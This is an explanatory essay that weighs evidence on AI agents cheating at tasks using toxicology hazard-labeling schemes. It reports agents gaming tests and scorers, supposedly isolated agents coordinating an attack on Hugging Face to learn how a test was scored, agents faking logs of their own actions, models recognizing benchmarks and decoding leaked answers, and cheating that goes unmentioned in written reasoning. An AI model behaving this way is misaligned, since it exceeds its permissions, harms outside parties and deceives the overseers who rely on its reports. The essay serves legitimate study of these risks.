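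Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, each with three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

Likely biases could make the measured rates too low or too high. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found an AI judge highly effective at spotting cheating, but only in clear cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The rates may also overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because researchers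 often build tests around an available shortcut, much as toxicologists use high doses.

The definitions of cheating also differ. AISI counts actions that are out of scope or against the rules. Gray Swan's scenarios include careless damage, such as the deleted file. A reviewer should not pool the two sets of rates.

### The real incidents

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found over six days at the company. Two of them work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

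The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the intended route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored.

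For a reviewer, this is closer to one case than to 1,200 observations, because the agents read each other's messages and about 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators received records of agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The records show what those agents did, but not what share of all agents would do the same.

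The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors, expected more, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

Reports from users cover more ordinary work but are much weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking, and the site presents them as unverified reports. Users can only complain about cheating they notice, so these reports can't show how common cheating is.

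### The mechanism

The training explanation makes cheating plausible, and Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The tests and the investigation record what agents did and wrote, not the computations inside the model. The agents' writing isn't a dependable guide to those computations, since AISI's models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. OHAT's reviewers would probably call this mechanistic evidence supportive but not strong, and leave the hazard label from the other two streams unchanged.

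### Which label fits?

OHAT's rules apply to health effects, but reviewers could borrow them here. Controlled tests would start at "high". The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% need not lower the rating, because it depends on the model, as tumor rates can depend on the strain of rat. The July incident would start at "low", because nobody controlled the exposure and there was no comparison group. The label for harm to people or organizations then depends on two judgments:

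| Reviewers' judgment | Incidents | Tests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in a test is only a warning sign of harm, so the tests lose a level | Low | Moderate | Suspected |
| Cheating in a test is close enough to harm | Low | High | Presumed |
| Nothing but the agents could have caused the break-in | High | Any | Known |

The last judgment is the most convincing. GRADE's developers accepted the colonoscopy evidence without a comparison group, and the evidence against the agents is more direct because investigators could read the messages in which the agents planned the attack. "Known hazard" is therefore a fair label for the most capable agents of 2026 as a class, even if such attacks are rare.

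The evidence does not support labeling every model a "known" hazard. No incident in this evidence involves Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, so reviewers could rate it no higher than "presumed" despite its 62.8% cheating rate. The evidence also does not rule out a hazard for any model. A conclusion of "not identified as a hazard" requires high certainty that there is no effect, and GPT-6.2 Astra still cheated in about one run in 125.

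None of the labels measures how often cheating agents harm anyone in ordinary use, which is a question of risk. A headline about a "known hazard" would invite readers to mistake the label for a measure of risk, as people do with IARC's groups.

### Where the analogy fails

Old studies of PFOA still count because the molecule is the same in every study, but AI developers replace their models within months, and the hazard can change with the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, whose test reports are dated six days apart, scored 18.6% and 8.0%. An assessment as slow as the EPA's on formaldehyde would describe models no longer in use.

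Reviewers could label a class of models and test each new model in it, much as EPA scientists suggest grouping similar PFAS. But similar models may not behave alike. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of training matter a lot.

There is no agreed measure of dose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses the number of linked steps in a task as a stand-in for longer work. Other possible measures are the number of agents, how long they run, and whether they have seen others cheat. Seeing others cheat had a large effect in Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This pattern looks more like the spread of an infection than the effect of a poison. Without an agreed measure, assessors can identify the hazard but can't carry out the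 dose-response step that comes next.

**The subject may know about the test.** *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about AI risks, describes a case from March. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. In this case, knowing about the test led to more cheating. A model might also behave better when it suspects a test, so reviewers can't predict the direction of the bias.

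It is hard to rule out that a model recognizes when it is being tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites an analysis of one developer's tests, which gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked basic awareness of its own situation. Clinical medicine is the closer comparison here, since patients also know that they are in a trial. But patients don't usually alter their medical records, whereas agents had faked part of the log of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined.

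**Developers hold much of the evidence.** Toxicologists face the same problem with unpublished company studies of glyphosate, but an independent laboratory can at least buy glyphosate and test it. Wijk and colleagues could not run the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they described. Their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to trace misbehavior back to particular training runs.

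Evaluators' income is another concern. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but sells private ones to developers. It keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

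The policy follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of such organizations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard doesn't cover pending job offers and can't stop evaluators from softening a report to keep their access to the next model. These concerns don't show that any result is wrong, but an evaluator who fears losing access could choose gentler scenarios and still run them all perfectly. Reviewers of AI evidence therefore have good reason to follow the Navigation Guide and rate financial conflicts as a separate item.
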